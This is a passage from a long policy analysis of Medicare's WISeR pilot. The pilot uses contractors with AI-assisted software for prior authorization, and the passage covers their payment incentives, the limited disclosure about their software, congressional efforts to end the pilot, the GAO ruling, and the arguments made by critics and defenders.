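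A contractor that earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points keeps the full $194. One that earns 60 to 84 percent of the points receives 95 percent of the payment, or $184.30, and one that earns less than 60 percent receives 90 percent, or $174.60. The worst quality score therefore costs the contractor $19.40 on this denial, which it could make up with about 11 percent more denials of the same value.

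CMS plans to audit whether decisions follow Medicare's coverage criteria. In addition to the multiplier penalty, the agency can withhold payments from a contractor or remove the contractor from the pilot. It also planned to base quality scores partly on processing measures and on surveys of the people who deal with the contractors.

The payment also depends on what happens after the first decision. The table assumes that the contractor has a full quality score.

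| What happens to the injection request | What the contractor earns |
|---|---|
| The contractor approves it | $0 |
| The contractor denies it and the doctor gives up | $194 |
| The contractor denies it three times within 120 days | $194, once |
| The contractor denies it, then approves a resubmission sent within 120 days | $0 |
| The doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal before CMS settles the account | $0 |
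| The doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal after CMS has paid the contractor | $194, which CMS takes back |

The contractor must pay for every review, including approvals and resubmissions, so it loses money on a wrongful denial that the doctor soon overturns. But it earns the same $194 whether the doctor gives up because the denial was right or because resubmitting is too much trouble. The Senate Finance Committee's background paper on the attempt to end the pilot, *Resolution to Provide for Congressional Disapproval of CMMI WISeR Model*, objects that contractors have a financial incentive to deny requests.

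If the doctor resubmits the request after the 120-day limit, CMS treats it as new. An approval would not cancel the contractor's payment for the earlier denial, and another denial could earn the contractor a second $194.

When a contractor denies a claim after treatment, CMS applies the same formula but uses the amount Medicare would have paid instead of the benchmark. It calculates payments for each quarter at least 120 days after the quarter ends, so that most reversals have time to appear. For the first quarter of 2026, doctors could resubmit requests until July 28. CMS may also advance contractors half of their expected payment.

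The contractor earns nothing from exempt doctors' requests, but it would have denied few of them, and it saves the cost of reviewing them.

### What CMS has disclosed about the AI

CMS requires contractors to use "enhanced technologies", which it defines broadly to include AI, machine learning and "algorithmic decision logic". The last could mean ordinary rule-based software, so a contractor might meet the requirement with little or no AI in the modern sense.

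The public knows which companies do the reviews, which coverage criteria they must apply, and that software may approve a request but may not deny one by itself. CMS collects figures from these companies on approvals, denials, processing times and reversals.

Much less is public about the software. CMS's FAQ on how the technology companies evaluate requests covers the coverage criteria and the clinician's review of denials, but does not describe the technology. Neither the FAQ nor the guides for doctors and contractors identify the models in use, their training data, or their error rates. They also do not explain what a clinician sees before confirming a denial.

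Without these details, it is impossible to tell whether any contractor relies on a frontier model of the kind Cantwell wants auditors to examine. The man in Ohio may not learn whether AI played any part in his case. CMS requires a denial letter to include a detailed explanation and instructions for resubmission, but not a statement about the use of AI. The contractor guide contains no commitment to publish contractors' quality scores.

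AI could influence a case before the doctor submits the request. As an example of an optional service, CMS suggests that contractors could nudge doctors toward evidence-based care while the doctors are filling out the request. A prompt about missing therapy dates would save time, but one that suggests a different treatment could change the patient's care without any denial appearing in the records.

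### Changes to the rules

The 2025 notice listed 15 services, but CMS postponed two of them before the pilot began. Since then, the agency has mostly adjusted billing codes and procedures.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Before launch | CMS postponed deep brain stimulation, because Medicare covers the first stage of the surgery only for hospital inpatients |
| December 23, 2025 | CMS postponed a minimally invasive treatment for narrowing of the lower spine, which Medicare covers through clinical studies. It also removed one neck fusion code and revised the contractors' payment method |
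| February 12, 2026 | CMS removed eight codes for skin substitutes, and stopped requiring review of a nerve stimulator code when doctors use it for sleep apnea |
| March 12, 2026 | CMS clarified that a code for epidural injections needs no review when doctors use it for other purposes, such as implanting a drug pump. It also added new codes for sleep apnea implants |
| April 2026 | Contractors could begin to approve part of a request |
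| July 2026 | The first exemptions for doctors with good records were due to begin |

The April change matters most to doctors who request several procedures at once. Previously, if one item failed the criteria, the whole request failed, and the doctor had to resubmit the items that had passed. CMS's two guides give different starting dates for the new rule, April 1 for doctors and April 6 for contractors. On April 6, CMS also corrected typographical and technical errors in the original notice, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2026).

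CMS first planned to hold contractors' payment for up to a year if a doctor resubmitted a denied request, and to adjust payments for quality once a year. Under the May 2026 guide, it makes both calculations for each quarter, after the 120-day wait. Contractors are therefore paid sooner, but they still have to return the money if a doctor or patient later wins an appeal.

On May 12, 2026, GAO decided that the notice creating WISeR was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. The federal health department had not sent the notice to Congress because it considered it guidance. GAO reasoned that the notice imposed new requirements on doctors and could affect whether Medicare paid their claims. The decision did not itself stop the pilot, but it supported the Democrats' case for using the act to overturn the notice.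 After the Senate's vote in July, CMS kept the power to add services, regions and contractors in later years, and it has said it will reconsider the two postponed procedures.

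## The case against WISeR

WISeR's critics include Democrats in both chambers of Congress, hospitals, physicians' groups and a digital rights organization. Their main complaints are that contractors profit from denials, that outsiders cannot inspect the software, that reviewers who have never met a patient can overrule the patient's doctor, and that people who chose traditional Medicare partly to avoid prior authorization now face it. Critics disagree about which complaint matters most, and this affects whether they want to fix the pilot or end it.

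### Profit from denials

The most widely shared objection concerns how WISeR pays contractors. Rep. Suzan DelBene, a Washington Democrat, and 34 colleagues wrote to House appropriators in March 2026 that paying contractors a percentage of what they deny creates "a perverse incentive to deny care" (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Washington's senators, Cantwell and Patty Murray, make the same objection. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, warned CMS in July 2025, before the pilot began, of a "clear risk" that contractors would refuse necessary care to save money, according to GAO.

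The objection looks stronger when WISeR is compared with how Medicare pays its other reviewers. Ordinary claims processors earn nothing extra from a denial. Recovery auditors earn a share of the overpayments they find, but GAO notes that they review only claims Medicare has already paid. The patient has had the treatment by then, so an auditor's mistake leads to a dispute over money, while a WISeR contractor's mistake can stop a patient from getting treatment.

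The contractor also has less to lose than a Medicare Advantage plan, which may have to pay for the hospital stay that follows a bad denial. If the man in Ohio gets worse without his injection, Medicare, not Innovaccer, pays for his later care. CMS takes back the contractor's payment when a denial is overturned, but the contractor keeps it when a doctor with a good case gives up.

The Senate Finance Committee's background paper adds that the for-profit companies eligible for this work include some backed by Medicare Advantage plans. Critics object that a business with ties to private insurance now judges medical necessity in the public program.

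### Software that outsiders cannot inspect

In *Floor Speech on WISeR Model*, Cantwell (2026) called the software a "black box computer algorithm" that comes between doctor and patient. The AMA had told CMS that a model trained on outdated, incomplete or biased records may recommend wrong denials or flag some groups of patients more often than others. A doctor who sees one denial at a time could not detect such a pattern.

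Critics have no proof that this has happened in WISeR, and they blame CMS for withholding the information that would settle the question. In September 2025, Murray and other Senate Democrats asked the agency how it would work with the companies on AI, why it had picked those six states, and why it had not invited public comment on a proposed rule. They had received no reply by the following May, according to *Murray, Cantwell Introduce Resolution To Overturn A.I.-Driven Program* (Office of Sen. Patty Murray). *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Democrats wrote to CMS again in June.

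The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records in March 2026. It has since published more than 800 pages in addition to the roughly 1,000 that EFF's Cohen (2026) describes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. The records include warnings that CMS sent to four of the six contractors in the program's first three months. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports that in March, CMS told Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington state, that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters. CMS also told the company that its denial patterns raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance.

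Both sides can cite the Virtix letter. CMS was supervising its contractor, as it had promised. But doctors who received blank letters could not have known why Virtix had refused their requests, regardless of whether software or a person was responsible.

EFF also calls for a broader remedy than the senators do. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) call for stronger legal limits on automated decisions throughout government. Ending WISeR would not create those limits, but a law based on the human oversight passage in Cantwell's framework might.

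### Doctors and reviewers

Hospitals and physicians' groups object mainly that WISeR interferes with treatment. The Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell's *Cantwell Presses RFK Jr. on New A.I. Filter Blocking Care* (2026) quotes three hospital leaders from Washington state. Tammy Buyok, who runs Yakima Memorial Hospital, objected to placing "for-profit technology company layers" between clinicians and care decisions. Susan Stacey of Providence Inland Northwest said doctors could not predict what the contractor would deny. Andrew Jones, a physician who heads Confluence Health, feared patients stuck in the process would turn to addictive painkillers.

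Several of the 13 services treat pain without opioids, so a delay can push patients toward the opioids that doctors are trying to avoid. Cantwell told the Senate about Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mail carrier with scoliosis and degenerative joint disease. Edgerly spent weeks in constant pain waiting for approval of an epidural steroid injection that his neurosurgeon had recommended.

Sen. Maria Cantwell's other main example is harder to interpret. Keith Magnuson, 83, used to walk up to six miles a day and can now barely manage 100 yards because of a narrowing in his lower spine. His doctor recommended a minimally invasive procedure called MILD. Her office says that he lost part of his treatment to a WISeR denial and now takes oxycodone every day. But MILD appears to be the spinal procedure that CMS postponed reviewing before the pilot began. The contractor may have denied another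 part of his treatment or reviewed the procedure by mistake, or the office may have misunderstood the denial. DelBene's letter also lists procedures whose review CMS had postponed, so some critics seem to have worked from the original list of services.

Cantwell also tends to describe the software as the decision-maker, telling the Senate that an "AI app" turned patients down. Clinicians must review every denied request, so her description is close to the truth only if they merely confirm what the software recommends instead of reviewing each request thoroughly.

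However, the complaint that reviewers overrule doctors would apply even without AI. Even a conscientious clinician at Innovaccer sees only the patient's file, while the doctor in Ohio has examined the patient. But examining a patient doesn't stop a doctor from ordering too many injections, and CMS created the pilot because some doctors do.

### The choice of traditional Medicare

DelBene and her colleagues argue that many people choose traditional Medicare because they expect their doctors, not insurance companies, to decide their care. Cantwell calls Medicare a promise to people who paid into it, and says 28 million Americans, more than 700,000 of them in Washington, have chosen the traditional program. They could have joined a Medicare Advantage plan instead if they were willing to accept its reviews.

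WISeR is among the largest expansions of prior authorization in the history of traditional Medicare, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it affects a small share of patients. Cantwell says about 18,600 people in Washington received the selected services in 2024, or under 3 percent of the state's residents in traditional Medicare. She puts the national number at 1.1 million, but most of those people would face reviews only if CMS extended the pilot. She told the Senate that the administration expects to expand it nationwide, while CMS has said only that it may add regions.

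Yaver points out the irony that CMS announced WISeR, which adds reviews to the government's own program, within days of celebrating a pledge by private insurers to cut back on prior authorization.

This complaint offers little support for new rules on health plans, because it assumes that plans are different. In her July speech, Cantwell said that private insurers and Medicare Advantage plans could do whatever they wanted. She exaggerated, since federal rules already restrict how Medicare Advantage plans deny care. She also seems dissatisfied with the plans' behavior. She and Murray were original cosponsors of a separate bipartisan bill, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, which would tighten prior authorization rules in Medicare Advantage. The complaints about hidden software and overruled doctors apply at least as well to health plans as to WISeR.

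### Cantwell's demands and Kennedy's reply

Cantwell raised the pilot with Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. at a Senate Finance Committee hearing on April 22, 2026. She told him that CMS was using AI as a "denial device" and that patients were waiting weeks to learn of a denial. Kennedy replied, "That kind of delay is unacceptable, and we will work with you on it." In her follow-up letter, she also quoted him as saying there were "probably kinks in the system" and offering to help "straighten it out".

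Kennedy accepted the complaint about delays but attributed them to the program being new. In the remarks Cantwell's office published, he did not concede that the contractors' pay or software was at fault. Her letter then asked him to commit to six changes.

| Cantwell's demand | Existing rule or practice | Effect on human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Decide standard cases within 72 hours and urgent ones within 24 | CMS's normal limits are three days and two days | Little, and a shorter limit could leave reviewers less time |
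| Have a human reviewer, not AI, write the explanation for every denial | A clinician must review a request before a denial, but may not have to write the letter | Reviewers would have to put their reasons into words |
| Stop assigning appeals to individual billing staff instead of the responsible provider or facility | Sen. Maria Cantwell's office says that only the employee who submitted a request can see it | None directly, but fewer cases would stall when an employee is away |
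| Publish the number of denials and the contractors' financial gains | CMS collects figures on denials and calculates the payments | Outsiders could look for suspicious patterns |
| Forbid a denial when the medical team has documented that it considered and ruled out reasonable alternatives | Contractors apply all of Medicare's coverage criteria | The treating doctor would gain authority over the reviewer |
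| Give Congress a written analysis of the results before any expansion | CMS may add services, regions and contractors in later years | Congress could judge the reviews before more patients face them |

The letter is the best available guide to what Cantwell might mean by "meaningful" human oversight, which her October framework does not define. Its demand for explanations by a human comes closest to a definition. A reviewer who has to write down why the Ohio man's records fall short probably has to open them first, and a doctor can respond to a specific reason. If Congress applied the same rule to health plans, it would also change the work of any plan that lets a language model draft its denial letters.

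Even so, a reviewer could accept the software's recommendation in a minute and then write two sentences to justify it. Cantwell did not ask for a minimum review time or a rule on what the reviewer must read. She also did not ask contractors to report how often their software recommends denial and how often the clinician disagrees. Those two numbers would test human oversight more directly than the total number of denials. If clinicians almost never disagreed, either the software would be very good or the review would be a formality, and auditors could check a sample of cases to determine which was true.

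The fifth demand goes well beyond oversight. If the Ohio man's doctor documented that medication and physical therapy had failed and that surgery would be too risky, Innovaccer could not deny the injection, even if no scan showed a cause that Medicare covers. This would protect patients from reviewers who know less than their doctors. It would also let a doctor who orders too much care pass the review by keeping careful notes, which would defeat much of the pilot's purpose.

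### Repairing the pilot or ending it

Some critics would keep a version of WISeR. The American Hospital Association has pressed for changes, according to Becker's *House committee votes to block funding for WISeR prior authorization pilot*. In its 2025 letter, the AMA also recommended ways to reduce the risks of AI and of the payment method. CMS could address many of these objections by paying contractors a flat fee for each review, publishing their error rates and enforcing its deadlines.

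DelBene believes traditional Medicare should leave these decisions to doctors. No improvement to the reviews would meet that objection, since even a fast, accurate and well-explained review is still prior authorization. Her proposed funding ban covers any model that brings prior authorization into traditional Medicare, with or without AI. Murray and Sen. Ron Wyden of Oregon also want to end the pilot, as does the Washington State Medical Association, which endorsed the repeal resolution before the Senate voted.

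Cantwell has argued both for repairing WISeR and for ending it. Her April letter reads like a plan for repair, but by July she was telling the Senate that WISeR "has to stop". She already supported a ban in December 2025, before the pilot started, as an original cosponsor of Murray's Seniors Deserve SMARTER Care Act, which would forbid CMS to run WISeR or any substantially similar model. DelBene and other House Democrats had introduced a House version in November, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Neither bill has become law. The six demands therefore look like the least she would accept while the pilot continues.

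### The GAO ruling

In December 2025, Wyden, Murray and two other Democratic senators asked GAO to decide whether the notice that created WISeR counted as a rule. If it did, Congress had an easier way to stop WISeR.

The Congressional Review Act gives Congress 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove a new rule. In the Senate, 30 members can sign a petition to force a resolution of disapproval to the floor, where opponents cannot filibuster it and it needs only a simple majority to pass. If the House also passes the resolution, and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto, the rule has no force and the agency cannot issue a substantially similar one without a new law.

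On May 12, 2026, GAO rejected the health department's argument about guidance, as it had before, including in a 2012 decision about welfare waivers. The department also argued that its models are voluntary and that WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged. GAO answered that the pilot is voluntary for the companies but not for the doctors.

GAO reasoned that changing who applies the coverage criteria can affect people's rights even when the criteria stay the same. It relied partly on a 1982 appeals court decision about home health agencies that could no longer send their claims directly to the government. Under WISeR, the claims processor still issues the formal denial but has to follow the contractor's finding. GAO concluded that the WISeR notice had in effect transferred the decision to companies that use new technology and are paid differently, which could change which claims Medicare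 pays.

GAO did not find that the transfer had harmed anyone, and it called the pilot's ultimate effect on coverage decisions "unclear". It concluded that the department needed to submit the notice before it could take effect. Sen. Patty Murray's office announced that GAO had confirmed the pilot was "functioning illegally", which is stronger than GAO's own wording. Failing to submit the notice is a serious procedural fault, but it is not evidence of whether the reviews are good or bad.

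### The Senate vote

Democrats introduced S.J.Res. 192 in the Senate and H.J.Res. 187 in the House on May 19, according to GovInfo's *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, an index to the Congressional Record. Wyden led the Senate effort. A later resolution with the same aim, S.J.Res. 198, was the one that reached the Senate floor.

On July 16, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the resolution, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). The vote was on whether to begin debate, so senators never voted on the resolution itself. Of those who took part, every Democrat and independent voted yes and every Republican voted no. Three Republicans and one Democrat were absent.

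Party mattered more than whether a senator's own state was in the pilot. The six Republicans from Ohio, Oklahoma and Texas voted against the resolution, and the six Democrats from Arizona, New Jersey and Washington voted for it. Even if the Senate had passed it, the House would have had to agree, and President Trump would have had to sign it, ending a program his own administration created.

The Senate has not revived the resolution, which will expire with this Congress on January 3, 2027. A new attempt would probably need another route, because the act's special procedures last only 60 days.

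### The House funding ban

Republicans were more willing to oppose the pilot in a House committee. On June 9, the House Appropriations Committee added an amendment to its 2027 health spending bill that would stop CMS from using federal money to run WISeR or any other model that adds prior authorization to traditional Medicare. The wording closely follows what DelBene requested in March. The committee said such proposals need "robust congressional oversight" and asked CMS to explain the pilot's effects and how the agency chose the states, according to Fierce Healthcare's *House Appropriations Committee takes aim at CMS' WISeR pilot*.

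Fierce Healthcare calls the vote unanimous. Becker's says it was a voice vote, which doesn't record individual positions. Republicans hold a majority on the committee, so the amendment needed at least some Republican consent to pass. But letting an amendment pass by voice vote is much easier than voting on the record to overturn a policy of one's own president, which may explain some of the contrast with the Senate.

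The bill that contained the ban was more divisive. The committee approved it by only 34 to 28, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act* (2026). Hanson reports that the bill then stalled and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left WISeR running. A year earlier, the committee had adopted a similar ban for 2026, but the final law left it out.

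The stopgap expires on December 11, 2026, and the next spending bill gives opponents another chance to insert the ban. If they fail, their position improves on January 3, when Democrats take control of both chambers, according to Hanson. They could then write the ban into their own spending bills from the start. Trump could still veto those bills, but doing so would risk a partial government shutdown, so he might accept a ban there that he would not sign by itself.

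## The case for WISeR and for AI-assisted review

To accept such a ban, the administration would have to give up a program it has strongly defended. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), issued on July 16, the day of the Senate vote, describes WISeR as a limited test aimed at services prone to fraud and overuse, and warns that Trump's advisers would recommend a veto.

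Defenders of WISeR argue that traditional Medicare gives doctors an incentive to do more procedures, and that some of the extra care doesn't help patients and some harms them. Medicare can try to recover its money after an unnecessary operation, but it can't undo the operation. They also say software can now approve straightforward cases almost immediately, so reviewing care in advance no longer has to mean a long wait.

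### How much care is unnecessary

People on both sides quote estimates of waste that cover very different amounts of care.

| Estimate | What it covers | Who cites it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent of health spending | All wasteful spending in the United States, by any payer | CMS and the Office of Management and Budget |
| More than $100 billion a year | Low-value care throughout the American health system | Yaver |
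| $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion in 2022 | Low-value services in traditional Medicare, as estimated by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment | CMS |
| Up to $1.8 billion out of $3 billion | Possible fraud, waste and abuse in the services WISeR targets | Office of Management and Budget |

The 25 percent figure is the least relevant to WISeR. CMS defines wasteful spending as anything that Medicare and other payers could cut without harming quality or health, which is broad enough to include high prices and administrative costs. Prior authorization does not lower prices, and it adds to administrative costs. The commission's range is more relevant, but even its upper end is less than 1 percent of the $1.03 trillion that Medicare as a whole spent in 2023. CMS (2025) quoted only the upper end when it launched the pilot.

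The White House's figure matters most because it covers the services under review. If Medicare wasted 60 percent of what it spent on them (the White House rounds this up to two thirds), reviewing every request is easy to justify. But the White House gave no years, states or method, and said only that up to $1.8 billion of the $3 billion "may have been" misspent. The $3 billion is also hard to reconcile with one of those services, skin substitutes, which cost Medicare more than $10 billion in 2024. The $3 billion may come from earlier years, or cover only the six states.

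CMS also defends the pilot as protection for patients. Its FAQ lists pain, bleeding, infection and anxiety among the possible effects of unnecessary procedures. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS office that tests new payment models, adds that low-value services raise patients' own costs. If a scan showed nothing pressing on the Ohio man's nerve, an injection would put him at risk of infection and leave him with his share of the bill, with little prospect of relief, so denying it would benefit him. Critics who describe denied patients rarely consider this possibility.

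CMS's most alarming figure comes from a 2019 study of Medicare claims, which estimated that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths. That is a good reason to pursue dishonest providers, but the study did not focus on the 13 services, and most doctors who order too many injections are not criminals.

A rule that CMS sees as protection can look like red tape to a patient. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) includes an interview with Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle rancher who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for several years for an epidural injection. This year his clinic wanted an additional visit "just to fill out a piece of paper" about how he felt. The paper was probably the follow-up pain score that Medicare's coverage policy requires. A defender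 of the rule would say that someone who gets four spinal injections a year for years should have a record of whether they work. But that doesn't explain why the clinic needed him to make a five-hour round trip to provide it.

### The example of skin substitutes

When Kennedy told senators in April that Medicare was "being ripped off", his main example was skin substitutes, according to Healthcare Dive. Doctors put these coverings, often made from donated human tissue, on wounds that do not heal. Medicare spent $256 million on them in 2019 and more than $10 billion in 2024, according to CGS Medicare, its claims processor for Ohio. Spending reached $14.4 billion in 2025, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Grothman Leads Roundtable on Tackling Medicare Fraud in Skin Substitutes Funding* (2026).

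*Medicare Part B Payment Trends for Skin Substitutes Raise Major Concerns* (2025), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), explains much of this growth. Medicare generally paid doctors 106 percent of a product's average sales price, but doctors could often buy it for much less and keep the difference, known as the spread. Suppose a doctor bought a product for $600 per square centimeter and Medicare paid $1,000. The doctor would earn $8,000 for covering a wound of 20 square centimeters, and another $8,000 for covering it again the next week. A more expensive product with a larger spread would earn even more, so manufacturers could win customers by raising prices.

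Patients' needs can't explain spending on this scale. TechTarget reports a Health Care Cost Institute analysis in which average spending per person in 2024 ranged from nothing in some counties to $3,132 in others. *Reining in Medicare Spending on Skin Substitutes* describes a model in which treating a wound left by skin cancer surgery cost about $6,000 to $210,000 with products made from placenta, compared with $120 to $480 when the wound was left to heal with ordinary clinic care.

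Prior authorization looks like an obvious remedy because Medicare Advantage plans use it widely and had no comparable surge. The plans cover more than half of people in Medicare, yet HHS OIG found that their use of skin substitutes and their spending on them were only a fraction of traditional Medicare's. But plans can also negotiate prices, so prior authorization may not explain the whole difference. The gap is much smaller for low-value care in general. CMS cites a study in which Medicare Advantage members received 9.2 percent fewer low-value services than people in traditional Medicare.

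Checking before payment can also prevent more fraud than chasing suspects afterward. CMS's fraud center suspended about $170 million in suspect payments for skin substitutes in 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). That was little more than 1 percent of what Medicare spent on them that year. A reviewer who asked for a photograph and a treatment history before each application might have stopped many more suspect payments. Someone who invents patients can invent records too, but doing so takes more work and leaves evidence for prosecutors.

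But the inspector general called for payment reform rather than prior authorization, and CMS has since made such a reform. On January 1, 2026, the day WISeR began, CMS started paying $127 per square centimeter for skin substitutes, according to the law firm Akerman's article *From Biologics to Bandages to Subpoenas*. CMS expected the change to cut spending on these products by nearly 90 percent, or $19.6 billion in 2026, according to HME News' *CMS final rule modernizes payment accuracy, cuts spending waste*. If that estimate is even roughly right, the new rate has removed most of the waste that WISeR's reviewers could have found.

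Skin substitutes therefore show that Medicare can lose enormous sums when it pays without checking, but they are weak evidence that WISeR is the right remedy. They do even less to justify reviewing the Ohio man's injection, which has no similar spread to attract fraud. For injections and most of the other services, the case for WISeR has to rest on ordinary overuse, which is real but less dramatic.

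### What the software adds

CMS's best example of fast review is Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, which tried an AI tool on requests for hip and knee procedures and reported that the tool could process 88 percent of them in real time. CMS also cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could automate 50 to 75 percent of the manual work in prior authorization, and a study in which a machine learning model nearly matched a group of physicians in judging which patients with a narrowed lower spine should have surgery.

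If the Ohio man's records plainly met the criteria, such a tool could approve his injection while he was still in the office. His doctor would know in advance that Medicare should pay, whereas in the past a denial could arrive after the treatment. Clinicians who no longer had to read the easy files would have more time for the difficult ones. This is the best argument for AI in these reviews, since it makes automation an aid to human oversight, but it depends on whether contractors use the time saved to spend longer on each doubtful case or to employ fewer clinicians.

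CMS itself calls the evidence on such technology "nascent". The Massachusetts figure comes from the insurer's own announcement and measures speed, not accuracy. The spinal study measured agreement with physicians, so a model could score well while copying their mistakes.

There is better evidence for prior authorization without advanced AI. After Medicare began requiring approval for repeated nonemergency ambulance rides, an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, even though reviewers refused some rides. Spending on several outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment, fell after Medicare introduced a similar requirement. These results support checking some services in advance, but because ordinary claims processors handled both programs, we don't know whether contractors who profit from denials would do so as safely.

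### Answers to the critics

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* gives the fullest reply to the charge that contractors profit from denials. CMS argues that its payment rules encourage contractors to decide correctly the first time, because each resubmission costs them money and brings no extra payment. That incentive works only if the doctor resubmits after a denial, so it does not address the critics' worry about doctors who give up on justified requests.

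Only an audit could catch a wrongful denial that nobody challenges, so the regular audits that CMS promises come closest to answering the objection, provided that auditors review enough of the requests that doctors abandoned. CMS also answers that contractors earn money only if they reduce "wasteful, inappropriate care", but the payment formula normally counts a denial as waste avoided unless someone overturns it, even if the care was appropriate.

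Letters that EFF obtained suggest that CMS enforces at least some of its rules. Hanson reports that in February CMS told Innovaccer that its online portal had missed an extended deadline, demanded a plan to fix the problem and threatened to withhold payments. But basic administrative failures like these are easier to detect than a clinician's poor judgment.

In their replies to CMS, two contractors blamed the launch for their delays. Genzeon took "full responsibility" for a backlog in New Jersey, where 459 cases were waiting for decision letters in early February, some for as long as 23 days. It wrote that it had dealt with most of the causes. CMS had learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Zyter replied that it had joined the pilot about a month later than the others, and that its problems were technical and "did not affect the clinical review process". Even if that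 is true, a sound decision doesn't help a patient whose doctor never receives it. Both explanations concern delays and don't establish whether the reviews were accurate.

A CMS spokesperson told Healthcare Dive in April that the agency had no evidence at that time of inappropriate denials, although CMS had written to Virtix a month earlier about denial patterns that raised questions. The spokesperson also pointed out that requests take longer when doctors send them through a claims processor, which may explain some of the delays in Washington.

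CMS usually answers the complaint that software makes the decisions by saying that licensed clinicians, "not machines", decide that a request fails Medicare's requirements. This restates the rule without answering critics who doubt that the clinicians examine each case properly. But CMS has gone beyond the rule in two ways. In the payment document, it promises that a clinician or "clinical reviewer" will examine every claim that a contractor reviews after treatment, which its other instructions left vague. It also planned to require access to relevant specialists, such as a board-certified orthopedic surgeon for resubmitted requests for knee surgery. That partly answers doctors who fear that reviewers know less than they do.

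CMS has a weaker answer to the complaint about contractors with Medicare Advantage backers. It planned to make contractors disclose their financial interests and document that their ownership creates no "clear conflict of interest". The strength of that safeguard would depend largely on what CMS considers a clear conflict.

CMS's plan to monitor patients' health is more substantial. It proposed to look for signs that a problem had persisted after a denial, such as more surgery or new prescriptions for pain medication, and possibly to track emergency visits and deaths. Andrew Jones of Confluence Health fears that patients who cannot get injections will turn to opioids, and this monitoring might detect it if they do. But CMS adjusts contractors' pay for accuracy and timeliness, not for these outcomes, and the data would show harm only after patients had suffered it.

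CMS also has a reasonable reply to Yaver, who found it ironic that the government was adding prior authorization while insurers promised to cut it. The agency argues that both policies aim for the right amount of review, because private plans review too much and traditional Medicare should review a little more where waste is common. Yaver agrees that overuse is a problem but asks whether it calls for "a hammer or a scalpel". A list of 13 services is closer to a scalpel, though that could change if CMS keeps adding services.

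WISeR's defenders have said least about its lack of transparency. Neither the White House nor CMS has explained why the public should not see each contractor's error rates. Publishing them would not require a company to reveal how its software works.

### The insurers' pledge

Private health plans also defend prior authorization. In *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms*, Thornton (2026), policy chief of the plans' trade group AHIP, argues that plans use it less than 10 percent of the time and that it protects patients from unsafe or wasteful care. Without it, Thornton says, employers and consumers would face a 5 percent increase in premiums annually. This could mean a one-time increase of 5 percent or an extra 5 percent every year, which would add more than 60 percent within a decade. Either way, the estimate is for eliminating prior authorization entirely, which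 is a much larger change than the human oversight of AI that Cantwell's framework asks for.

In June 2025, dozens of insurers signed a six-part pledge to reduce and speed up prior authorization, and Kennedy and Oz announced it with them. CMS lists three of the pledge's goals: clearer communication about decisions and appeals, real-time approval of most requests by 2027, and review of all clinical denials by medical professionals.

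A year later, AHIP reported that plans had eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, or 11 percent (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026, *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*). That implies a starting total of about 59 million, which seems low because Medicare Advantage plans alone made nearly 50 million determinations in 2023. The count may leave out many plans or many kinds of request. A drop in requests also doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrongful denials, since a plan gives up little by dropping a requirement for a service it almost always approves.

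Some insurers have told Sausser and Rayasam that they will not carry out every part of the pledge. Greg Murphy, a Republican congressman and physician who took part in the original announcement, now says the pledge has "no teeth". Other payers are still joining the effort. *Five major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that in October 2026 five large companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, promised similar reforms in the plans they fund for their employees.

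On January 1, 2027, participating plans will begin to adopt common documentation standards for 66 services. They also aim to answer in real time 80 percent of the requests that arrive electronically with all the necessary information. If half of all requests arrived that way, the target would cover 40 percent of the total. The standards should raise the share that arrive complete, because doctors will no longer have to guess which records each plan requires.

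AI will probably give many of these instant answers. The promise of human review for denials can hold only if those answers are approvals or requests for more records, because no clinician can review a denial in real time.

Asked how the voluntary standards fit with possible legislation, Thornton said that they meet or exceed federal and state rules in certain cases, particularly on response times, and that plans welcome work on "common-sense improvements". In that answer, Thornton neither accepted nor rejected a legal requirement for human review, and did not mention the main advantage of a law, which is that a regulator could punish a plan for breaking it, whereas nobody can punish an insurer for dropping part of a voluntary pledge.

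No insurer or insurers' trade group appears to have responded publicly to Cantwell's framework. 商傳媒 quoted none in its article on what the framework means for health plans, and Thornton did not mention the framework when asked about legislation a month after Cantwell published it. Insurers may see little reason to comment on principles that have no legislative text and are mainly about frontier developers.

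Health plans' reaction to a bill would probably depend on which decisions a person had to review. A rule limited to denials would add little burden for honest plans, which have already promised to have a person review them, unless it also set a minimum review time or made plans report how often clinicians overrule the software. A rule that also covered approvals would make the real-time target impossible to meet. It would also delay care for patients whose requests nobody disputes, which would give insurers a strong argument against it.

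## What is known about delays, denials and savings

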